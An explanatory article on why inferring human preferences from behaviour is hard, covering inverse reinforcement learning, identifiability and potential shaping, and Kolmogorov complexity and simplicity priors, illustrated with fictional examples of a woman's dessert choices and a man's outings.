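# Why Inferring Human Preferences from Behaviour Is Hard for AI: Kolmogorov Complexity and Combinatorial Explosion

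## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have done it with purchases since the 1930s. Engineers now do it with clicks, car journeys and demonstrations of chores, because an AI system acting for someone needs a description of what that person wants, and few people can write one. The task is hard for two reasons. First, the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and reasoning errors, and choosing the shortest explanation does not pick out the right one. Second, the number of possible preferences multiplies as situations gain features, goals and people, until no computer could check them one by one.

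Even in a very small example, it is hard to tell what someone wants from what they do. Ana has dessert every evening. She always takes cake when she is tired and fruit when she is rested.

Suppose a woman eats cake for dessert when she is tired and fruit when she is rested. Her tastes may change with her tiredness, so that she always gets what she wants. She may want fruit every evening but lack the willpower to choose it when she is tired. Or she might have no preference and eat cake on tired evenings out of habit. All three explanations fit every dessert she has eaten.

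Ana is fictional, but real people do something similar. In *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) asked people to memorise a number, walk to another room and choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way. Among those memorising seven digits, 63% chose cake, compared with 41% of those memorising two. They suggest that the pull of cake is automatic, while thinking about its consequences takes spare attention. That may well be the mechanism, but the experiment compared groups, so it shows a tendency rather than a clean switch like Ana's. It also leaves open which dessert the people memorising seven digits really wanted.

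### The vocabulary

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In Ana's example, a situation, or *state* s, is either "tired" or "rested", and an *action* a is either "cake" or "fruit". A *policy* π gives an action for every state, so it fully describes someone's behaviour. Ana's policy is π(tired) = cake, π(rested) = fruit.

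A *reward function* R represents a person's preferences by assigning a number, R(s, a), to how much they want to take action a in state s. A *planner* p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it represents all of the person's reasoning, including every bias and lapse. The equation p(R) = π means that a person who has preferences R and reasons according to p behaves according to the policy π.

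An observer sees π at most. Both p and R are hidden, and the observer has to guess them together. One such guess is a *planner-reward pair*, and a pair that produces exactly the observed policy is a *compatible pair*. Ana's three readings are all compatible pairs:

| Reading | Tired: cake, fruit | Rested: cake, fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing taste | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes whichever option has the higher reward |
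| Weak will | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward when rested; takes cake when tired, whatever the rewards |
| No preference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes cake when tired and fruit when rested, whatever the rewards |

The 1s and 0s are a convenience. What matters is which option has the higher number.

*Regret* is how much reward someone loses by following one policy instead of the best one. In symbols,

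Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the total reward, on average, that a person following π collects from state s onwards, V\*(s) is the most that any policy could collect, and both totals count reward by R. Take ten evenings, four tired and six rested, and suppose that dessert has no effect on how tired Ana is the next day, so that the evenings simply add up. On the changing-taste reading the best possible total is 10, Ana collects 10, and her regret is 0. On the weak-will reading the best possible total is again 10, but she collects only the 6 from her rested evenings, and her regret is 4. Her behaviour is identical in the two calculations.

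The difference starts to matter when someone else acts on the guess. Suppose an automated assistant chooses Ana's desserts for those ten evenings. If it serves cake on tired evenings and she is weak-willed, she loses 4. If it serves fruit every evening and her tastes do change, she also loses 4. If it tosses a coin on tired evenings, she loses 2 on average under either reading, and no menu would keep her average loss below 2 under both.

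### Why not just copy her?

A copy of Ana's policy would be enough to predict her behaviour perfectly, but there are two main reasons to want her reward function as well.

One reason to infer Ana's reward function rather than copy her behaviour is to do better than she does. If weak will explains her choice, a system that copies her will repeat her mistake every tired evening, while a system that has her reward function can serve the fruit.

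The other is to act in situations she has never faced. Suppose Ana moves somewhere that takes evening dessert orders only in the morning, so she must choose while rested what she will eat when tired. Her old policy doesn't cover morning orders, but a reward function still implies a choice, which is cake if her tastes change and fruit if her will is weak. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is little record of how Danes behave under a lower tax. By estimating what drivers want from their cars, researchers could predict what they would do under untried tax rates.

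A learner that only has to copy a good performer at a familiar task can do so without knowing what the performer wants. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the level of an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This guarantee is much less reassuring when the learner is copying Ana on a tired evening, because she may not want it to match what she does then.

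### From Samuelson to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of *revealed preference* in a 1938 article. According to Econlib, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. If someone could have had either of two things and took one, the choice reveals a preference for the thing taken. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson's reputation as a behaviourist who hoped to free economics from talk of utility rests on a misreading. From about mid-1938, Moscati argues, Samuelson favoured an ordinal theory of utility, in which only the ranking of options matters.

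Revealed preference comes with a consistency test. Someone who takes cake when fruit is available should not, on another occasion, take fruit when cake is available. Ana fails this test every week if cake counts as the same good whether she is tired or rested, but she passes if "cake when tired" and "cake when rested" count as different goods. Counting them as different treats tiredness as part of what she wants, which is the changing-taste reading, while counting them as the same makes tiredness look like interference. Her choices alone do not settle which way to count, and this ambiguity existed long before anyone tried to automate the inference.

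Rawat and Rust trace several later lines of work. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman studied how to recover the objective behind an observed control system. In 1973 Daniel McFadden inferred preferences from one-off choices that look partly random to an observer, and in 1987 Rust extended the method to sequences of choices, where each decision affects the next. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the machine-learning version of the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

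Inferring preferences from behaviour is appealing partly because reward functions are hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a programmer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It also quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But Ng and Russell saw from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the behaviour is optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy does equally well.

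### Noisy rationality

Ng and Russell's original problem assumed that the person being watched acts optimally. People plainly do not, so most later work relaxes the assumption a little. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with errors that are random and not systematic. For a one-off choice the usual formula is

P(a | s) = exp(β R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β R(s, a′)),

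where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. When a choice has later consequences, the expected total reward that follows from it takes the place of R(s, a). Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this as the most common model of human choice in machine learning and AI alignment, where it goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person settles on the best one. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, someone with β = 1 takes the better option about 73% of the time, and someone with β = 3 about 95% of the time.

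A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 3 can use Ana's ten evenings to compare two reward functions, "cake when tired, fruit when rested" and "fruit always". The rested evenings don't distinguish between them, because both functions make fruit equally likely on those evenings. On each tired evening, the first function makes Ana's choice of cake e³, or about 20, times as probable as the second does. Over four tired evenings, this ratio grows to e¹², or roughly 163,000 to one. The learner is right to favour the first function if Ana's tastes change when she is tired, but if she chooses cake because her will is weak, it is wrong, and every further tired evening like these multiplies the odds for the wrong function by about 20.

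Inferring preferences from behaviour goes wrong when a model treats a systematic lapse as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, the extra pull of a reward that is close at hand. In one example, an agent eats at a donut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, which is only slightly better than chance, but it is based on just three meals. It does better because the researchers included temptation in the list of possible planners beforehand.

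Machine-learning researchers often interpret the randomness in the formula as error. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, and the choice only looks random because the observer cannot see everything that affects it. Both interpretations can lead to the same choice probabilities. But if a noisily rational fruit-lover takes cake one evening, she made a mistake under the first interpretation, while under the second she had a reason nobody else could see and lost nothing.

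### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who argues that human values are "too complex" for a machine to learn might have any of three problems in mind.

Behavioural data may not be enough to determine a person's preferences. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind determine it uniquely, and Ana's is not. Her case isolates this problem because her reward function is only four numbers and the candidates are easy to list. A larger sample would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the policy perfectly, and still prove that any reward function fits it under some planner. New kinds of data also require assumptions to interpret. If Ana, ordering in the morning, asks for fruit on a day when she expects to be tired, that looks like good evidence of weak will, but only if the observer assumes that her choice when rested shows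 what she prefers when tired.

A description of a person's preferences may simply be long. A telephone directory, for example, is easy to understand but takes many digits to write down. Kolmogorov complexity defines this length precisely, as the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object.

Finding the answer may take too much searching. A sudoku's clues allow only one solution, which is just 81 digits long, so all of the difficulty is in finding it.

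These problems call for different remedies. A faster computer would not help Ana's observer, and looking longer at a sudoku's clues adds no information. Rawat and Rust likewise treat identifying rewards and handling the computation needed for large decision problems as separate challenges. How badly identification fails depends on what the observer may assume about the planner. The most generous assumption is that the person makes no mistakes.

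## How much would a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveal?

Someone who makes no mistakes still leaves an observer guessing about much of their reward function, even if the observer knows their complete policy.

Ben, who is also fictional, moves between home, a café and a park. From home he can walk to the café or the park, and from either of those he can only walk home. Going to the café gives him a reward of 1, going to the park gives him 3, and walking home gives him 0. Each step of delay halves what a reward is worth to him now, so his *discount factor*, γ, is 0.5.

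If Ben goes to the park every time, his total is 3 + 3/4 + 3/16 + … = 4. Each visit counts a quarter as much as the one before, because every second step is a walk home. If he goes to the café once and to the park every time after that, his total is only 1 + 4/4 = 2, so he chooses the park.

### Changes that leave no trace

An observer who sees Ben go to the park every time cannot rule out that he wants nothing, because if reward is zero everywhere, every action is equally good and any behaviour is rational. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This rule excludes zero reward, but it chooses among explanations that fit Ben's behaviour equally well, so his behaviour is not evidence for the rule.

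Adding a constant to every reward also leaves Ben's behaviour unchanged. If every reward rises by 10, including those for walking home, the total for every policy rises by 20. The unit doesn't matter either, since multiplying every reward by 7 multiplies every total by 7. If only the café's reward changes, Ben still goes to the park for any value below 3, whether 2.9 or minus a million.

*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ to

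R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the café has a potential of 6 and the other two places have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 1 | 0.5 × 6 − 0 = 3 | 4 |
| Home to park | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Café to home | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 | −6 |
| Park to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original Ben prefers the park, while the shaped Ben prefers the café but dreads the walk home from it. The shaped Ben earns 4 − 6/2 + 4/4 = 2 from one café visit followed by a lifetime of parks, and 4 from going to the park every time, the same totals as before. The bonus of 3 for reaching the café cancels the penalty of 6 one step later, because that penalty counts for half. The same cancellation happens along any path, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state.

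In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping always preserves the best policy. They also proved that, apart from shaping and positive rescaling, no change to the reward function preserves the best policy in every environment. Many other changes can preserve it in a particular environment, as the café reward of minus a million shows.

### Occasional slips reveal more

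A noisily rational Ben reveals more than a perfectly rational one, because he chooses the worse option less often when it would lose him more reward. Going to the park is worth 2 more to him than going to the café, so with β = 1 he chooses the park e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%, of the time. An observer who knows β can infer the difference of 2 from the 88%. This rules out a café reward of 2.9 and also zero reward everywhere, under which Ben would choose each place half the time.

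Potential shaping survives, and a short derivation shows why. Let V(s) be the value to Ben of being in state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there. In the version of noisy rationality that the theorem uses, with β = 1,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where E averages over the states that might come next and the sum runs over the available actions. Taking the logarithm of the last line and rearranging gives

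R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy, the discount factor and where each action leads, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V can be any function at all. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −V, so shaping is the whole of what stays hidden. (Adding a constant is the special case in which every state has the same potential.)

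Economists had a version of this result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 and restates it to say that two reward functions lead a noisily rational person to the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the result to problems with infinitely many states and actions.

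Counting makes the theorem less surprising. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. Ben's example has four rewards and one informative probability, the 88%, so three numbers are undetermined, one for each place.

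Setting V to zero everywhere gives the solution R(s, a) = log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust call the "trivial estimator". It is awkward because it fits the observed policy perfectly but only restates that policy as a reward function. For Ben, it assigns −2.13 to the café, −0.13 to the park and 0 to each walk home. In the formula for V, the exponentials turn these rewards back into probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Every place therefore has the same value, so Ben has no reason to think ahead, and his immediate rewards alone reproduce his habits exactly.

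### When the café moves

Suppose the café reopens on the ground floor of Ben's building, so he no longer has to walk home after a visit. Three reward functions that fit his old behaviour equally well now predict different behaviour.

| Reward function | Café | Park | Walk home from café | Café share before | Café share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12% | 29% |
| Shaped | 4 | 3 | −6 | 12% | 95% |
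| Log of the policy | −2.13 | −0.13 | 0 | 12% | 12% |

With his original rewards, Ben goes to the café more often than he used to, because he can go out again sooner afterwards. With the shaped rewards, he hardly goes anywhere else, because the walk he dreaded is gone. With the log-policy rewards, he carries on as before, and would do so wherever the café or the park moved, because all places have the same value to him. An assistant that planned Ben's outings using the shaped rewards would send him to the café every time, for a true total of 2 when he could have had 4.

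This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee, which covers every environment but assumes that the shaping term depends on where Ben actually ends up. After the move, the café visit leads from home to home, so if someone recalculated the term, it would be zero and the café would be worth 1 again. But an observer who has learned a table of rewards for states and actions has a 4 that depends on the old geography, and doesn't know which part of it came from shaping. A change in Ben's patience causes a similar problem, because the shaping term contains γ.

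*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proved that the log-policy rewards give the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as actions lead where they used to and the discount factor stays the same. For example, always going to the park beats always going to the café by 2.67 under both Ben's true rewards and the log-policy ones. The result also covers a person who loses some of their options, so an observer can safely predict what happens if a café closes, but not what happens if it moves.

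In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward function that reproduces today's journeys need not predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a road closure. In principle, shaping alone would not cause this problem, because a toll of known cost adds the same amount to every candidate reward function and a closure only removes options. But Tran and colleagues point out that a flexible reward function can also absorb the effects of recording errors, routes that were never available and congestion. Congestion is a particular problem because it changes when drivers change their routes.

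Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after the reward had been learned. A robot trained with a method whose reward depended on the original body failed completely. A second method learned a separate potential to account for the shaping, and with its reward the robot developed a new crawling gait. However, Kang shows that the second method's guarantee holds only if the reward depends only on the state, each action's outcome is certain, the set of states is sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

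### Which ambiguities can new environments remove?

Moving the café would let Ben's observer test the rewards in the table. If Ben then goes there 29% of the time, the shaped and log-policy rewards are both wrong.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to divide ambiguities into two kinds. An ambiguity is *representational* if no environment could expose it. Adding a constant to every reward or changing the units creates this kind of ambiguity, which is harmless because it doesn't affect behaviour. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An ambiguity is *experimental* if the environments used so far don't expose it but others could. In their example, an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x may care only about x, or may also get a smaller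 reward from a square y on the way. Rearranging the walls can show which is true, and even how far away x has to be before the agent settles for y.

Zero reward also counts as representational in this scheme, though it fits the category less well. Amin and Singh assume perfect choices, and any choice is perfect for an agent that wants nothing, so no series of experiments can rule out zero reward. They therefore require the right answer only when the agent does want something.

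Whether the ambiguity from potential shaping matters depends on how the observer writes the reward function down. If rewards can depend on the next state, a shaped reward function gives the same best policy as the original in every environment with the same discount factor, so the ambiguity is harmless. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, as in the table that misled Ben's assistant, the two functions can give different best policies in a new environment.

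An experimenter with complete control over the environment can learn a perfectly rational agent's preferences in surprisingly few trials. Amin and Singh first offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs in each trial, until they have found its best and worst states. They then have it choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, adjusting the odds until it is nearly indifferent. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 27 trials are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to place the others on the scale.

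Amin and Singh more or less concede that nobody can rearrange a person's life like this. They also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

For noisily rational people, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. The person must have the same rewards in both, the observer must know the discount factors and where actions lead, and the environments must differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for that difference. The environments fail if shaping the rewards with one potential in the first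 and another in the second can produce the same new table, and that table differs from the original by more than a constant. The observer then cannot use the person's behaviour to distinguish the two tables.

Ben's two towns fail this test. Moving the café shows how he feels about the walk home from it, but he might still love the park more than it seems and dread the walk home from there. The observer has to move the park too, in a third environment, before only a constant remains unknown. The observer needs three environments because Ben has so few choices. Two environments give one equation for each action in each state, four in his case, but there are six unknown values, one for each place in each environment. More options in each state would give more equations.

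Even when the equations have a unique solution, they can be close to redundant, so small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues note that this often matters in practice. Predicting behaviour in a new environment can be easier than recovering the rewards completely. Rawat and Rust report that Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found conditions under which a learned reward transfers without being fully identified. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), analysed several kinds of data, including people's comparisons of whole sequences of actions, and found that many reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

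Economists often fill this gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, such as leaving a shop without buying. The policy then determines the other rewards. Kang describes this as a normalisation that rules out no preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Whether the assumption is harmless depends on what the observer wants to do next. Any assumed values will fit Ben's present behaviour, but they can change the predictions about what he will do after the move. If the observer sets the café's reward at 0, when it is really 1, and correctly sets the reward for the walks home at 0, the inferred reward for the park is 2 and the predicted share of café visits after the move is 22% instead of 29%.

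### Beliefs and desires

So far the observer has known what Ben believes about his surroundings. Suppose now that the café is sometimes shut, that walking to a shut café is worth nothing to Ben, and that the observer doesn't know how likely Ben thinks it is to be open. Ben's choice depends on the reward for an open café multiplied by the probability he gives to finding it open. He has the same 88% chance of choosing the park if the reward is 1 and he is certain the café is open as he does if the reward is 5 and he thinks there is a one-in-five chance. In the second case he likes an open café better than the park, but usually goes to the park because he thinks the café is probably shut.

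Telling Ben that the café is open today would distinguish the two possibilities, provided he believed it. If the café's reward were 1, he would still choose the park 88% of the time, while if it were 5, he would choose the café 88% of the time. Without such an intervention, the policy contains far too little information to determine both beliefs and desires. With three states and two actions in each, it takes 18 probabilities to fully describe what someone expects, and the policy provides only three numbers.

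One common solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it can mislead. If the café is always open but Ben wrongly thinks it is usually shut, the observer will conclude that he doesn't much care for cafés. When desires are known, an observer can instead infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that treats winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0. With these rewards fixed, and some restrictions on the form beliefs can take, the researchers could use where servers aimed to infer what they believed about their chances.

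The planner includes a person's beliefs, their patience and the amount of noise in their choices. Every identification result in this section takes most of the planner as known and, most importantly, assumes that Ben's errors are random. The same assumption would mislead someone observing Ana if she is weak-willed.

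## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and why might a preference for simplicity help?

An observer who cannot assume that Ana reasons well could still prefer the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is vague without a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

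Suppose Ana's dessert can depend on 20 yes-or-no facts about the evening, such as whether she is tired, whether it is raining and whether she has a guest. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, kinds of evening, and a complete policy assigns cake or fruit to each. Written as a table, with a 1 for cake and a 0 for fruit, the policy takes 1,048,576 bits. But if Ana has cake when she is tired and fruit otherwise, a short program can print the whole table by going through the kinds of evening in order and checking only whether she is tired. The program takes about 40 characters, or 320 bits, in an ordinary programming language.

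The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. For Ana's table it is at most 320. If she had instead tossed a coin once for each kind of evening and stuck to the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table itself would print it. There are far fewer short programs than possible tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the table.

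### Which programming language?

The length of a description depends on what its reader already has. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of *Hamlet*. One reader needs the full text, another can use a compressed file, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

The *invariance theorem* puts a limit on this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

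|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program written in B gives a program in A that prints the same string and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

The constant can still be large compared with K(x). A 10,000-bit interpreter is about 1% of the length of the coin-toss table but 31 times the length of the program for Ana's tiredness rule. The constant c can also be much larger than 10,000. If someone designed a language in which the one-bit program "0" prints one particular coin-toss table, the interpreter would have to contain that table, and c would be over a million.

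Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if two languages are fixed in advance, the theorem guarantees that the complexities they give a sequence, divided by its length, converge as the sequence grows. But if the sequence comes first and someone chooses the languages afterwards, the two complexities can differ by any amount. Comparing two short explanations of one person's behaviour is closer to the second case. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language for their results, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

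### Why no program can compute it

"The smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has only 57 letters, so it seems to define a number that no phrase that short can define. This is Berry's paradox, and a version of it proves that no program can compute K(x) for every x.

Suppose a 50,000-bit program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, uses the first program to find the complexity of each, and prints the first string with a complexity above 1,000,000. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The second program consists of the first program, a loop and the number 1,000,000, so it might be 51,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can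 print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

Making the first program longer doesn't avoid the contradiction, because 1,000,000 can be replaced with a larger number n. This adds only about log₂ n bits to the second program, so some n is always large enough.

The length of any program that prints x is still an upper limit on K(x). Ruling out shorter programs is difficult because some of them will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

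### What people use instead

The easiest way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity is with a file compressor. *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity* (Olifer, 2017) estimates the complexity of an agent's behaviour by recording its actions as a string of bits and compressing the string with gzip. A file of 1,024 zero bytes shrank to 35 bytes, while 1,024 random bytes grew to 1,053, because gzip adds some bytes of its own. But a compressor can miss patterns. Gzip would hardly shorten the first million binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

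Another substitute, *minimum description length*, adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known. An outcome to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so less likely outcomes take more bits. Suppose Ana is tired on 40% of evenings. The model "cake on 40% of evenings, at random" might take 50 bits to describe, and each dessert then takes 0.97 bits on average. The model "cake when tired" takes 320 bits to describe, but the desserts then take none. The random model gives the shorter total for about 278 evenings, or nine months. After that, the tiredness rule has saved more than the 270 extra bits needed to describe it.

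Engineers training neural networks more often use *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the training objective, typically on the size of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that this is close to a penalty on program length for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. In these networks, the smallest total weight that can compute a function f grows in proportion to K(f)/log₂ K(f). The theorem is about the smallest possible weights, which training may not find.

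### Why prediction needs a bias

Suppose an observer predicts Ana's desserts by treating all 2^1,048,576 possible tables as equally likely. After seeing her dessert on 1,000 different kinds of evening, the observer can rule out nearly all of the tables, but 2^1,047,576 still fit. Exactly half of those have cake for the next new kind of evening. The observer therefore gives cake a 50% chance, and will do the same for every new kind of evening until Ana has been through them all, which would take almost 2,900 years.

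This is an example of a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which shows that no method of prediction beats chance when averaged equally over every possible pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit these three examples, and an equal number of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0.

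The past success of simple rules is a reason to favour them only if the observer already has some bias about how past problems relate to new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a list of past problems and their solutions is itself a table with missing entries, so the same counting applies to the next problem on the list.

### The simplicity prior

A *simplicity prior* supplies that bias by giving an L-bit explanation a starting weight of 2^−L, the chance of producing its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 320-bit explanation therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a 330-bit one. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, a condition usually included in the definition of K.

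Each time Ana has dessert, the observer discards the programs that predicted the wrong one, and the rest keep their relative weights. Suppose "cake when tired" correctly predicts her dessert on 1,000 evenings. So do many programs that follow the same rule but make an exception for one kind of evening that hasn't come up yet. But specifying that kind of evening takes 20 bits, so each of these programs has at most about a millionth of the weight of "cake when tired". The observer can therefore predict Ana's dessert on a new kind of evening with some confidence.

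The simplicity prior does well when the table is compressible and correspondingly worse when it is not, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Using the prior therefore assumes that people's behaviour has short descriptions.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a mixture of all programs, weighted in this way. Let μ(x) be the probability that one program of length L gives to a whole sequence of desserts x, and ξ(x) the probability that the mixture gives to it. The mixture includes that program with weight 2^−L, so ξ(x) is at least 2^−L μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

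−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + L.

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, and the first term on the right is the program's total loss. The mixture's loss exceeds the program's by at most L bits, however long the sequence is.

For Ana, the 320-bit program predicts every dessert correctly, so its loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 320 bits. Each evening on which the mixture gives her actual dessert a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to that loss, so there can be at most 320 such evenings, however long the predictions continue. If she had filled in her table by tossing coins, the limit would be about a million bits, which is no better than guessing 50:50 on each kind of evening.

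Solomonoff's own bound also covers behaviour that is partly random. If a program of length L computes the true probability μₜ of cake on evening t, and ξₜ is the mixture's prediction, then

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (L ln 2)/2,

where E is the average over the ways the evenings might turn out. For L = 320 the total squared error is at most 111. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

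No computer can run this method exactly. Sterkenburg proves, using an argument based on one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method could succeed on every computable pattern. For example, a diner could run a copy of the prediction program each evening and eat whichever dessert the program rates less likely. The diner's behaviour would be computable, but the program would never learn to predict it.

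Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the mixture predicts well. The argument for the bound holds for any nonzero starting weights, with L replaced by −log₂ of the program's weight. Any set of weights also expresses a preference for short descriptions in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and suggest measuring description length given everything the observer already knows. They prove that another method can outpredict theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but observers who know different things will still start with different weights.

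### Charging for running time

A short program may take an extremely long time to run. Leonid Levin's measure, *Kt*, takes this into account:

Kt(x) = min (length of p + log₂ of the number of steps p takes),

where the minimum is over all programs p that print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. Suppose a 200-bit program prints x in 2^60 steps and a 230-bit program prints it in 2^20 steps. K favours the first program, but Kt favours the second, by 250 to 260.

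Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and prints it gives an upper limit, B, on Kt(x). A program of length ℓ can beat B only if it finishes within 2^(B−ℓ) steps, so a computer can run each candidate for that many steps and then stop it. The search is finite, though usually far too long to carry out.

It seems reasonable to penalise running time when explaining human choices, since Ana picks her dessert in seconds. The penalty is small, though, as even 10^40 steps, far more than all the world's computers have ever carried out, would add only 133 bits.

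### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

Ordinary neural networks often behave as if they had a simplicity prior, although nobody programs one into them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used a small version of Ana's table, with 7 yes-or-no inputs and therefore 128 entries, which allows 2^128 possible tables. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times, recorded which table it computed each time, and estimated each table's complexity, K, with a compression method. The probability of a table fell roughly as 2^−K, so a simple table was far more likely to come up than a complex one before any training.

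They then trained networks on 64 of the entries and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit any set of 64 training entries, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the true table was simple, but did badly when it was very complex.

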